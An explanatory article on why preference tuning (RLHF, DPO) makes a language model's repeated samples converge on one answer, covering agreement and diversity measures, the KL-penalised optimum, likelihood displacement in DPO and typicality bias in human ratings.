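# Preference tuning and the convergence of repeated samples toward one answer

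## Repeated samples, preference tuning and what makes an answer predictable

A language model is a program that computes the probability of each possible continuation of a text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write their replies by drawing at random from those probabilities, so the same question can get a different answer each time, though the answers are often nearly the same. Developers usually train assistants on judgements of which response is better, a step called preference tuning, and models' answers tend to vary less afterward. Researchers call it mode collapse when a model's outputs concentrate on one or a few answers even though many would be acceptable.

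Agreement, correctness and predictability are separate properties of a model's answers. Repeated samples agree if they match one another, and they are correct if they match the truth. They are predictable if someone who hasn't seen them can guess the answer. A model may give the same answer every time even if that answer is wrong or outsiders can't guess it in advance.

### How a model draws an answer

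Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The program draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the response is complete. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

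Many responses can express the same answer, so an answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that express it. Calculating this sum requires a rule for when two responses give the same answer, which is simple for multiple-choice questions and mathematics problems but not for open-ended questions. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) treats two responses to a multiple-choice question as equivalent if they select the same option, and two responses to a mathematics problem as equivalent if their final results are equal, regardless of the reasoning.

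Users and developers can adjust the randomness through a setting called temperature. The program divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they are, a lower one sharpens them, and as the temperature approaches zero the program always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding). Suppose a question has four possible answers, each a single token, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. These become roughly 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03 at temperature 0.5, and 0.33, 0.28, 0.23 and 0.16 at temperature 2. The ranking of single tokens never changes, but because temperature acts on each token separately, the ranking of longer answers can.

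Agreement figures therefore mean little without the sampling settings. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled at temperature 0.6 and kept only the most likely tokens at each step, those that together make up 95% of the probability. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) used temperature 1.0 for the main measurements, so the absolute numbers in the two papers are not directly comparable.

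### From base model to assistant

In pretraining, the first stage, a network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that a base model given one quiz question may well continue with another, because quiz questions in its training data usually come one after another.

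Post-training covers everything after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to imitate good responses to example prompts. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but according to *WildTrace* (2026), developers typically compute the error only on the response and use the prompt as context.

The next stage, preference tuning, uses comparisons instead of examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those comparisons. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

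Many recent recipes add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the outcome, for instance whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests. RLVR uses no preference ratings. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) follows Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe, and runs SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order.

Real pipelines depart from this sequence. Karouzos and colleagues describe three branches of Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released checkpoints from every stage. The Think branch, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and the Instruct branch, which answers directly, both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, but Instruct's SFT starts from the Think model that has already finished SFT. The RL-Zero branch skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning to the base model. These branches matter because comparing a base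 model with a finished assistant measures the effect of all the stages together, not of preference tuning alone.

### Agreement and the best guess

The top-answer share is the probability of the model's most frequent answer to a prompt. In the four-answer example at temperature 1, it is 0.40, so someone who always guessed that answer would be right 40% of the time. The agreement rate is the probability that two independent samples give the same answer. It is the sum of the probabilities that both samples give each answer, which here is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, call this the collision probability. They also use its inverse, which is the number of equally likely answers that would give the same agreement rate. Here it is 1/0.30, or about 3.3 answers.

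An outsider could run the model once and guess whatever answer comes out. This guess is right at the agreement rate, 0.30, which is lower than the success rate of always naming the most common answer. The agreement rate can never be the higher of the two. Suppose the answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and the largest is m, which is the success rate of naming the most common answer. The agreement rate is the sum of the terms pᵢ × pᵢ. Replacing one factor in each term with m cannot lower the sum, and because the probabilities add up to 1, the new sum is m. The two rates are equal only when all the answers the model ever gives are equally likely, which includes the case of a single answer.

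The top-answer share, m, also cannot exceed the square root of the agreement rate, because m² is one of the terms in the sum. The top-answer share is therefore between 0.30 and 0.55 when the agreement rate is 0.30, and between 0.81 and 0.90 when the agreement rate is 0.81. The two measures are nearly equal when samples agree often.

Reaching 0.40 requires knowing which answer is most common, and a few samples are a poor guide to that when the answers are spread out. An outsider who draws three samples and guesses the most frequent answer, choosing at random if all three differ, is right 31% of the time, which is hardly better than copying one sample.

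A predictable answer can still be false. Karouzos and colleagues drew sixteen samples per question on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and took the most frequent answer. For every model they tested, this majority vote was less accurate than a single greedy answer because the samples converged on the misconception.

### What the other measures capture and miss

Entropy is the average surprise of an answer, where an answer with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. The four-answer example has an entropy of 1.85 bits, against 2 bits for four equally likely answers and zero for a model that never varies. Entropy gives rare answers more weight than the agreement rate does, so it can mislead about how easy an answer is to guess. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.4 and sixty others with probability 0.01 each, its entropy is 4.5 bits and its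 agreement rate is only 0.17, yet the best guess still succeeds 40% of the time. Small samples also limit the entropy that can be observed, and ten draws can show at most 3.32 bits, however varied the model is.

Some papers report token entropy, the uncertainty over the next token averaged along a response. Measuring it takes little compute because one response is enough. But much of this uncertainty may be between two ways of phrasing the same thing, so a model's token entropy can remain considerable even when its answers hardly differ.

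For longer texts, researchers usually measure semantic diversity, the extent to which responses differ in meaning. An embedding model converts each response into a vector, a list of numbers, so that responses with similar content have vectors pointing in similar directions. The embedding distance of a set of responses is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs. It is 0 when all the vectors point the same way and close to 1 when the responses have little in common. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that similarity is only a proxy for sameness of meaning. "You should accept the offer" and "You should not accept the offer" share a topic and nearly all their words, so an embedding may place them close together even though they recommend opposite decisions.

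The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of distinct outputs. The calculation puts the pairwise similarities of K responses in a matrix, divides it by K, finds the eigenvalues of the result (which add up to 1) and takes the exponential of their entropy, using natural logarithms. Identical responses score 1, and K wholly dissimilar responses score K. Sixteen responses that fall into two unrelated groups of eight identical texts score 2; if the groups have twelve and four members, the score is about 1.75. The score is easy to interpret, but every flaw in the embeddings affects it. Karouzos and colleagues, who report both measures, warn that agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

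The single-cluster rate is the share of questions on which all sampled responses fall into one group of equivalent meaning. It depends heavily on the grouping method. Liu drew ten responses to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions and found a rate of 40% when grouping by shared pairs of characters and 79% when grouping by embeddings. This is a single-author preprint, but a gap that large is reason enough to distrust any single-cluster rate quoted without its method. A better algorithm would not entirely solve the problem. *Calibrated?* (2026), which used a language model to group answers to medical questions, points out that open-ended responses can often be grouped in several valid ways, depending on the level of abstraction.

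Even with perfect grouping, the rate is coarse, because nine matching answers and one different answer count the same as ten different answers. Ten matching answers also don't prove that the model never varies, since a model with a top-answer share of 0.9 will give them about 35% of the time.

Wording and decision can also move in opposite directions. On WritingPrompts, a set of story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that the finished Olmo 3 Think model used more varied vocabulary than the base model, with the measure rising from 0.23 to 0.80, but its stories resembled one another more, with embedding distance falling from 0.54 to 0.20. On PRISM, which covers contested topics and values, the phrasing of the Think model's samples converged, but a classifier that judges whether one text implies or contradicts another found more contradiction than implication between them. The researchers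 could not tell whether this reflected a real range of stances or incoherence. In either case, the embedding distance would have misled someone trying to predict a yes or a no.

### Three kinds of outsider

How well an outsider can predict a model's answer depends on the information they have, and the outsiders in this literature fall into three groups. An outsider with access can run the same model on the same prompt as often as the budget allows. An outsider with a record has the model's past answers to other prompts but not to this one. A newcomer has neither access nor a record, and knows only other models or a general description of this one.

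With enough samples, the outsider with access learns which answer is most common and, by guessing it, predicts correctly at a rate equal to the top-answer share. Nobody can beat that rate on a fresh independent draw without more information about that draw. For this outsider, high agreement therefore means high predictability, and the bounds above show how closely the two are related.

A newcomer who hasn't seen a model's answers may be unable to predict them even if the model never varies. Suppose a model must pick one of ten options and always picks the same one. Its agreement rate is 1, its entropy is zero and every diversity measure is at its minimum. A newcomer with no reason to favour any option still has only a one in ten chance of guessing the answer. After seeing one answer and being told that the model never varies, the newcomer can predict every later answer. If the model instead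 picks among the ten at random, the newcomer's chance stays at one in ten however many answers they see.

The two cases differ in where the uncertainty comes from. An outsider's total uncertainty about an answer A is H(A) = H(A | D) + I(A; D), where D is the model's distribution. The first term is the variation within the model's answers, the entropy that would remain even if the outsider knew the distribution exactly. The second is the outsider's ignorance of the distribution, the entropy that learning it would remove. The table applies this to a newcomer who considers all options equally likely. In the last row, the newcomer knows that the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 but not which answer has which probability.

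| Model | Agreement rate | Newcomer's success | Success once the distribution is known | Total uncertainty (bits) | Variation within the model | Ignorance of the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same one of ten options | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 3.32 | 0 | 3.32 |
| Ten options at random | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 0 |
| Four answers, order unknown | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 1.85 | 0.15 |

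If training turned the random picker into the repeater, its samples would go from almost no agreement to perfect agreement, but the newcomer would be no better at predicting its answer. The newcomer's uncertainty would now come entirely from not knowing which answer the repeater gives, rather than from variation between samples.

The same split holds for agreement rates. Skobelev and colleagues use a standard identity, E‖X‖² = ‖E X‖² + Tr Cov(X), to isolate the variation between repeated training runs of a model. The identity also applies when X is the model's list of answer probabilities and the randomness comes from the outsider's uncertainty about that list. For the repeater, this gives 1 = 0.1 + 0.9. The outsider expects the model to have an agreement rate of 1, the outsider's own blended forecast (ten options at 0.1 each) has an agreement rate of 0.1, and the remaining 0.9 measures how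 far apart the ten candidate distributions are.

How predictable a model's responses are depends on the model used to measure it as well as on the model that wrote them. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) measures diversity by running several responses to one prompt through a separate base model and recording how surprising the last one is given the earlier ones. If the model under study keeps repeating one response, the surprise drops sharply to near zero, while with pure noise it stays high. On artificial test sets, the older GPT-2 rated coherent responses of several types as more diverse than scrambled ones, once the score took plausibility into account, but Qwen2.5-3B ranked them the other way round. The researchers think Qwen2.5-3B, the stronger model, had picked up the template behind the scrambled text.

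The outsider with a record can predict the model's answer to a new prompt better than chance only if the model's behaviour on other prompts carries over. If the repeater always takes the first option in the list, the outsider can learn this habit from a few past answers and use it to predict the next choice. If its fixed choice varies from prompt to prompt without any pattern, the outsider still has only a one in ten chance of guessing correctly, even after seeing a thousand past answers.

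## Why the training objective concentrates probability

RLHF raises the average reward of a model's responses and charges the model for moving away from its starting distribution, which usually comes from SFT. For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of response y, π(y) the tuned model's probability and r(y) the reward. Training tries to maximise

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π₀),

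where E is the average over responses drawn from the tuned model. KL(π‖π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log π(y) − log π₀(y) over the same responses, in natural logarithms. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the tuned model concentrates on responses that the starting model seldom gave. The weight β sets the price of each unit of divergence.

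### The optimum

If β is zero, the model does best by always giving the highest-scoring response, because any other response would lower its average score. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress that this would happen even with a perfect reward and a training run that tried every possible response.

With β above zero, the best distribution is

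π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To prove this, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(y) = β log π*(y) − β log π₀(y) + β log Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the objective makes the terms in π₀ cancel and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term is the same for every π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the single best choice. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) and *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) both prove the result this way.

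The formula gives the probability of a complete response, and summing it over all the responses that express one answer gives the probability of that answer. Before dividing by Z, this sum equals the answer's probability under the starting model times the average of exp(r(y)/β) over the ways that model would word it. If every wording earns the same reward, the formula applies to the answer as it would to a single response. If rewards differ and β is small, the average depends mostly on the wordings with the highest rewards.

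### How a small majority becomes near-certainty

Suppose two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.5. The optimal policy multiplies the odds in favor of the better answer by exp(0.5/β). At β = 1 the factor is 1.65, and the answers end at 62% and 38%. At β = 0.1 the factor is 148, and the better answer ends above 99%. The agreement rate rises from 0.50 to 0.53 in the first case and to 0.99 in the second.

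The penalty is too weak to prevent this at β = 0.1. Dropping one of two equally likely answers entirely adds log 2, about 0.69, to the KL divergence. At β = 0.1 the penalty is therefore only 0.069, while the average reward rises by 0.25. At β = 1 the penalty would be 0.69, which exceeds the gain, so the model shifts only some of the probability from the lower-reward answer to the other.

Only the ratio of reward to β matters. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a quoted value of β means little without the scale of the rewards.

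That scale has a natural meaning when the reward model comes from human comparisons. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))). The reward gap is then the logarithm of the odds among raters, and a gap of 0.5 corresponds to 62% of raters preferring A. If the starting model was indifferent between the two, the optimum at β = 1 reproduces the raters' split. At any other β it raises their odds to the power 1/β, as in this table for two answers that start out equally likely:

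| Raters who prefer the answer | Its probability at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 62% | 62% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested how β affects this. They trained models on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable actions and favoured the action that matched one cultural value, such as individualism. More training steps and a weaker penalty both made the trained side more dominant, including on topics outside the training data. Because the researchers deliberately made the signal one-sided, the result is more direct evidence for the role of β than for the amplification of a narrow majority.

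### What the starting model contributes

Dividing the optimum for one answer by the optimum for another removes Z:

log[π*(A)/π*(B)] = log[π₀(A)/π₀(B)] + (r(A) − r(B))/β.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this equation to argue that the objective's optimal solution often has little variety, so even unlimited computing power and perfect optimisation would not help.

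They identify two causes. The first is a weak penalty combined with unequal rewards. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by exp(100), or more than 10⁴³. The second is equal rewards, which occur in RLVR when several answers are correct. The second term of the equation is then zero at every β, so training never raises the odds of a rare correct answer relative to a common one. Take the four answers with starting probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and suppose only the first and last are correct. With a small β, the wrong answers vanish and the correct ones end at 0.8 and 0.2. The agreement rate rises from 0.30 to 0.68, although the ratio between the two correct answers is still 4 to 1.

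When the rarer of two answers has the higher reward, β determines which one is more likely after training. In one of the paper's simulations, a response with a reward of 0.75 started out 6.7 times as likely as a response with a reward of 1. According to the formula, the two become equally likely at a β of about 0.13, and the higher-reward response is more likely only when β is below that value.

The argument assumes that training reaches the best possible distribution and that the network can represent it. It also depends on a strict definition of variety, which requires every high-reward response to have high probability. An optimum that preserves uneven probabilities among good answers can therefore count as a failure.

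To test the theory, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to pick 1 or 2 with equal probability. Either number earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. According to the formula, equal rewards should leave the ratio between the two numbers unchanged. This explains why training did not even them out, but not why one of them disappeared. Unless the starting ratio was already extreme, training must have made the output more lopsided than the optimum.

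The researchers propose mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), which changes the rewards. The anchor is the response with the highest starting probability among those that score above a threshold. Every other response above the threshold receives the anchor's reward plus a bonus of β times the difference between the anchor's starting log probability and its own. In the equation above, the bonus cancels this difference, so all responses above the threshold are equally likely at the optimum. With MARA, many runs of the number task produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

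*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different standard, called preference matching. On questions of opinion, the model should give two answers in the same proportion as raters prefer them. Even at β = 1, the optimum does this only if the starting model gave both answers equally often, because it multiplies the raters' odds by the starting odds. Suppose 60% of raters prefer tea to coffee, but the starting model recommends coffee nine times out of ten. The odds of tea become (0.6/0.4) × (0.1/0.9), or one to six, so the tuned model recommends tea 14% of the time. At β = 0.1, it would recommend tea 86% of the time. A β of about 0.16 would give the right 60% on this prompt, but other prompts would generally need a different β.

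Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse: the starting model gives one answer almost no probability, and the tuned model's output doesn't reflect the preferences of people who favor that answer. Their theory assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model or its extension to more than two options, that the network can represent any distribution, and that training finds the optimum. It also assumes a perfect reward model, to show that the bias would remain even then.

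As evidence that such extremes occur, the researchers drew pairs of responses from two open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the starting model often gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because every extra token lowers a response's probability. Two responses of different lengths can have extreme odds even when they recommend the same thing, so the measurement doesn't show that the starting models' *answers* were equally lopsided.

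Their solution replaces the KL penalty with a bonus of −log π(y), whose average is the entropy of the model's responses. The optimal probability of a response is then proportional to exp(r(y)) and no longer depends on the starting model. But staying close to the starting model had also kept the text readable. OPT-1.3B trained this way had a perplexity (the inverse of the typical probability per token) above 2,300, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF, and some of its output no longer read as natural sentences. The researchers therefore applied the new term only to responses whose probability under the starting model exceeded a threshold, and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

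On Llama-2-7B at β = 1, the best version of this compromise reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences, measured as KL divergence, from 2.23 to 1.57. It also reduced the entropy of the responses from 1.05 to 0.79, making them less varied. The aims of matching the reward model's preferences and keeping responses varied may therefore conflict.

Changing the type of divergence may not prevent this concentration. Xiao and colleagues prove that the bias they identify persists across a broad family known as f-divergences. GX-Chen and colleagues find that reversing the direction of the KL penalty gives a different optimum, which can also concentrate on one answer. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about alternative divergences, which they argue researchers have neglected as a way to stop RLVR from reducing a model's chance of success over several attempts.

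### The optimum as a Bayesian update

Korbak and colleagues read the same formula more favourably, as Bayesian inference, in which a prior distribution is multiplied by the strength of the evidence and renormalised to give a posterior. The starting model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence and the optimum is the posterior. On this reading, RLHF revises the starting model's distribution in light of human preferences. They credit the KL penalty with preserving the fluency and diversity that training on reward alone would destroy.

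*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents a proof that the penalty prevents mode collapse. If the starting model gives every response some probability, so does the optimum, because exp(r(y)/β) is never zero. This is true but offers little protection, because it allows a response to have a probability of 10⁻⁴³, which is too low for the response to appear in a sample in practice.

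The two sides accept the same mathematics, and their disagreement is partly about what counts as collapse. Korbak and colleagues use the term for a model that has narrowed to one response or a small set of top-scoring ones, while GX-Chen and colleagues apply it whenever some good responses have become improbable. The two sides also disagree about the starting distribution. In the Bayesian reading, it is knowledge worth keeping, whereas Xiao and colleagues consider it a source of bias and GX-Chen and colleagues consider it an obstacle to giving good answers equal chances.

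How far probability concentrates depends on the size of reward gaps relative to β, which is an empirical question. For two equally likely answers to end up no more uneven than 90 to 10, their rewards must differ by less than about 2.2β. At β = 1 that allows a considerable gap, but at β = 0.001 the limit is 0.0022, and few pairs of responses are likely to score so nearly alike on a continuous reward model. Calling the optimum a posterior doesn't change this, since strong evidence concentrates a posterior too. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers limited guidance on choosing training settings. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to maximizing average reward itself, which a KL penalty can only oppose, and only if developers tune it carefully. On the formula alone, that description is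 more accurate, because the penalty can preserve variety but nothing in the objective ensures that β is large enough.

### DPO on paper and in practice

DPO uses the optimum to avoid training a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula expresses the reward through the model that would be optimal for it: r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the next step, which is to substitute this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. Only the difference between two rewards matters there, so Z cancels. For a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, DPO then minimises

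−log σ(β log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)]),

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). With enough comparisons of every pair of responses and perfect optimisation, the result is the same π* as in RLHF, including its amplification of small majorities. Real data may contain only one judgement of a pair. The loss then keeps falling as the gap between the two responses widens, without ever reaching a minimum, so a single vote has the same effect as a unanimous one.

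The loss also depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, not on how high either one is. If the chosen response falls from 0.4 to 0.2 while the rejected one falls from 0.2 to 0.02, the ratio rises from 2 to 10 and the loss improves, although 38% of the total probability has moved to other responses. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log probability of chosen responses during such training.

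"Unintentional Unalignment" reports that preference training can make the preferred answer less likely, even with one prompt and one-token answers. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes", so the answer hardly changed. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and raised the probability of "Yes". In a larger experiment, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals on unsafe prompts cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. The ideal solution to the training objective cannot lower the refusal rate if the reward ranks refusals highest.

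Razin and colleagues trace displacement to the network's internal vectors. When the chosen and rejected responses have similar vectors, an update that lowers the probability of one tends to lower the other's too. This is consistent with what would happen if the network stored a separate adjustable score for each one-token answer. A DPO step on a single pair would then raise the chosen score, lower the rejected one by the same amount and leave the others alone, so the chosen answer would always gain probability. Displacement therefore requires answers that share parameters, as they do in any real network.

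The DPO loss also has unequal gradients with respect to the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. The gradients with respect to their log probabilities are equal in size, but the gradient with respect to each probability is inversely proportional to that probability. If the chosen response has probability 0.5 and the rejected one 0.05, the gradient is ten times as large for the rejected response. Halving the rejected response's probability to 0.025 lowers the loss as much as doubling the chosen response's probability to 1 would. DPO can therefore achieve much of its reduction in loss by suppressing responses that were already rare, and the loss on that pair doesn't determine where the freed probability goes.

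### Where real training departs from the theory

These results describe the optimum, which training may never reach. Developers often stop early, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) remarks that an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping once the divergence reaches a chosen limit. Xiao and colleagues argue that early stopping reduces the bias without removing it, because training still moves toward a biased target. A limit on divergence doesn't necessarily protect variety either. Raising an answer's probability from 10% to 100% requires a divergence of only log 10, or about 2.3, if the wording stays as varied as before.

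However, actual training runs can stay far from collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a reward model and counted how many functionally distinct responses it gave per prompt. The average was 4.01 before training and 3.96 or 3.88 after, depending on which of two standard algorithms they used. With standard errors of about 0.25, these differences are too small to show any narrowing, though a measure of semantic diversity fell from 0.220 to about 0.193. The number task had collapsed almost completely under the same kind of objective, so the formula alone is a poor predictor of how much diversity a given run will lose.

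Korbak and colleagues' account also does not describe the path that training takes. They note that it does not explain why, in 2022 experiments by Bai and colleagues, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence throughout training.

Even at the optimum, predicting which answers gain probability requires knowing both the reward and the starting probabilities. Human comparisons shape the reward, which may favour qualities that nobody intended, such as typical phrasing. Someone who knows only that β was small can expect the model's samples to agree, but cannot predict what they will agree on.

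## Human ratings and the preference for typical text

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that a tuned model's samples converge on whatever was most typical before tuning. They argue that people who rate responses prefer familiar, conventional text to equally good but less usual text, a preference they call typicality bias, and that training amplifies it. Because the bias is in the ratings themselves, it could cause mode collapse even with a perfect reward model and perfect optimisation.

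If the hypothesis is right, someone who has never seen the tuned model's answers could predict many of them by finding the answer the base model gives most often to each prompt.

### What the psychological experiments measured

Zhang and colleagues derive the hypothesis from several lines of research in psychology, including work on the mere-exposure effect. In 1968 Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, Chinese-like characters and photographs of faces up to 25 times each. The more often people had seen a face, the more they liked it, and the more often they had seen a word or character, the more favourable a meaning they guessed for it.

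In 2004, Rolf Reber and colleagues reviewed experiments that varied how easily people could take something in (processing fluency), for instance by changing the contrast between a shape and its background. People tended to like the clearer shapes more. In related experiments, they were more likely to judge a statement true when its colour made it easy to read.

Schema congruity theory concerns how well something fits the category people have in mind. Zhang and colleagues take it to predict that people accept information less critically when it matches their expectations. However, a 1989 study they cite, by Joan Meyers-Levy and Alice Tybout, only partly supports a preference for the typical. People in that study evaluated moderately unusual new products more favorably than both typical and very unusual ones.

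These experiments varied repetition, legibility and fit with a product category. Participants never chose between two competent answers to a question, one more conventional than the other. The results make typicality bias plausible, but they don't show whether raters of model responses have it.

### How the bias would sharpen a model's answers

Zhang and colleagues write the reward for a response y as

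r(y) = q(y) + α log π₀(y),

where q(y) is the response's true quality, π₀(y) is its probability under the base model and α is the strength of the typicality bias. They also include a noise term that depends only on the prompt and cancels out. Substituting this reward into the closed-form optimum of KL-penalised training gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(q(y)/β) exp(α log π₀(y)/β) = π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(q(y)/β),

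because exp(α log π₀(y)/β) is the same as π₀(y) raised to the power α/β. Among equally good responses, the factor exp(q(y)/β) is constant. The tuned model therefore follows the base model's probabilities raised to the power 1 + α/β and rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose four equally good answers have starting probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If α equals β, the power is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.30. Dividing each square by 0.30 gives the second row of the table.

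| Strength of the bias | Power | Answer probabilities | Top-answer share | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 1 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| α = β | 2 | 0.53, 0.30, 0.13, 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| α = 3β | 4 | 0.72, 0.23, 0.05, 0.003 | 0.72 | 0.58 |

For one-token answers, a power of 2 has the same effect as sampling at temperature 0.5. When answers have equal rewards, the bias increases the probability of already common answers relative to less common ones, whereas without it the ratios between them would stay the same. The order of the answers doesn't change, so always guessing the base model's favourite would match the tuned model's answer 72% of the time at power 4, compared with 40% without the bias.

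The bias can also keep a better answer from becoming the more likely one. Suppose the answer starting at 0.1 is better than the one starting at 0.4, and β is 0.1. Without the bias, the better answer overtakes the common one if about 53% of unbiased raters would prefer it. When α is three times β, that share must be about 64%.

An outsider can rely on this only to a limited extent, because the power applies to complete responses and one answer may have many wordings. Suppose the base model gives answer A in a single wording with probability 0.4, and answer B in ten wordings with probability 0.06 each. B is more common, at 0.6. Squaring the probability of each wording leaves A with 0.16 and B with ten times 0.0036, or 0.036, so A ends up with 82% of the total. An outsider who named the base model's most common answer would then usually be wrong.

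The derivation also assumes that training starts from the base model, whereas RLHF usually starts from an SFT model. For equally good responses, the optimal probability is then proportional to the SFT model's probability multiplied by the base model's probability to the power α/β. A preference for typical text can therefore make the model more varied. For example, if A is four times as likely as B under the base model and SFT has reversed those odds, a bias of α = β makes the two answers equally likely, and the agreement rate falls from 0.68 to 0.50.

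### The test on HelpSteer

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in real ratings using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They then computed each response's average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. Finally, they fitted a logistic regression that predicted which response was rated more helpful from the difference in these averages. The coefficient on that difference is their estimate of α.

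The *Verbalized Sampling* manuscript submitted to ICLR 2026 gives estimates of 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07. The paper later appeared at ICML 2026, and the abstract listed there keeps the claim but contains no figures for this test.

In the matched pairs, a response one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of the higher helpfulness rating. If equally typical responses win half the time, such a response wins 59% or 60% of the time. The manuscript's figure of 17 to 19 percentage points is larger because it compares a response one standard deviation less typical than its rival with one that is one standard deviation more typical. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness, the researchers obtained somewhat lower estimates of α, 0.46 and 0.49. An association this strong is very unlikely to be chance.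 But the results from the two base models use the same responses and ratings, so they do not independently confirm each other.

Two equally correct responses can still differ in clarity, completeness and how well they suit the question. HelpSteer also contains ratings for coherence, complexity and verbosity, so a stricter comparison could have matched responses on those as well.

Length is a particular concern because the regressions do not adjust for it. The first few tokens of a text are hard to predict, and a short text has few later tokens to bring the average surprise down. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) encountered this problem when measuring the predictability of short stories in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* One model's entire story was the word "Silence", which scored 6.2 nats of surprise per token (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit), while typical stories scored about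 2. Placing the prompt before the story reduced this distortion. Zhang and colleagues' probabilities also take the prompt into account, but length may still have some effect. If raters prefer longer answers, and those answers have higher average log-probabilities, the regression will attribute part of the preference for length to typicality.

Fluency may also be a merit. Text to which a base model assigns very low probability is often ungrammatical, garbled or off topic, and raters are right to mark it down. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite earlier findings that the quality of generated text falls at both ends of the likelihood range. A single coefficient cannot represent a relation that rises and then falls. The coefficient may be positive simply because the dataset contains more responses that are too strange than too bland.

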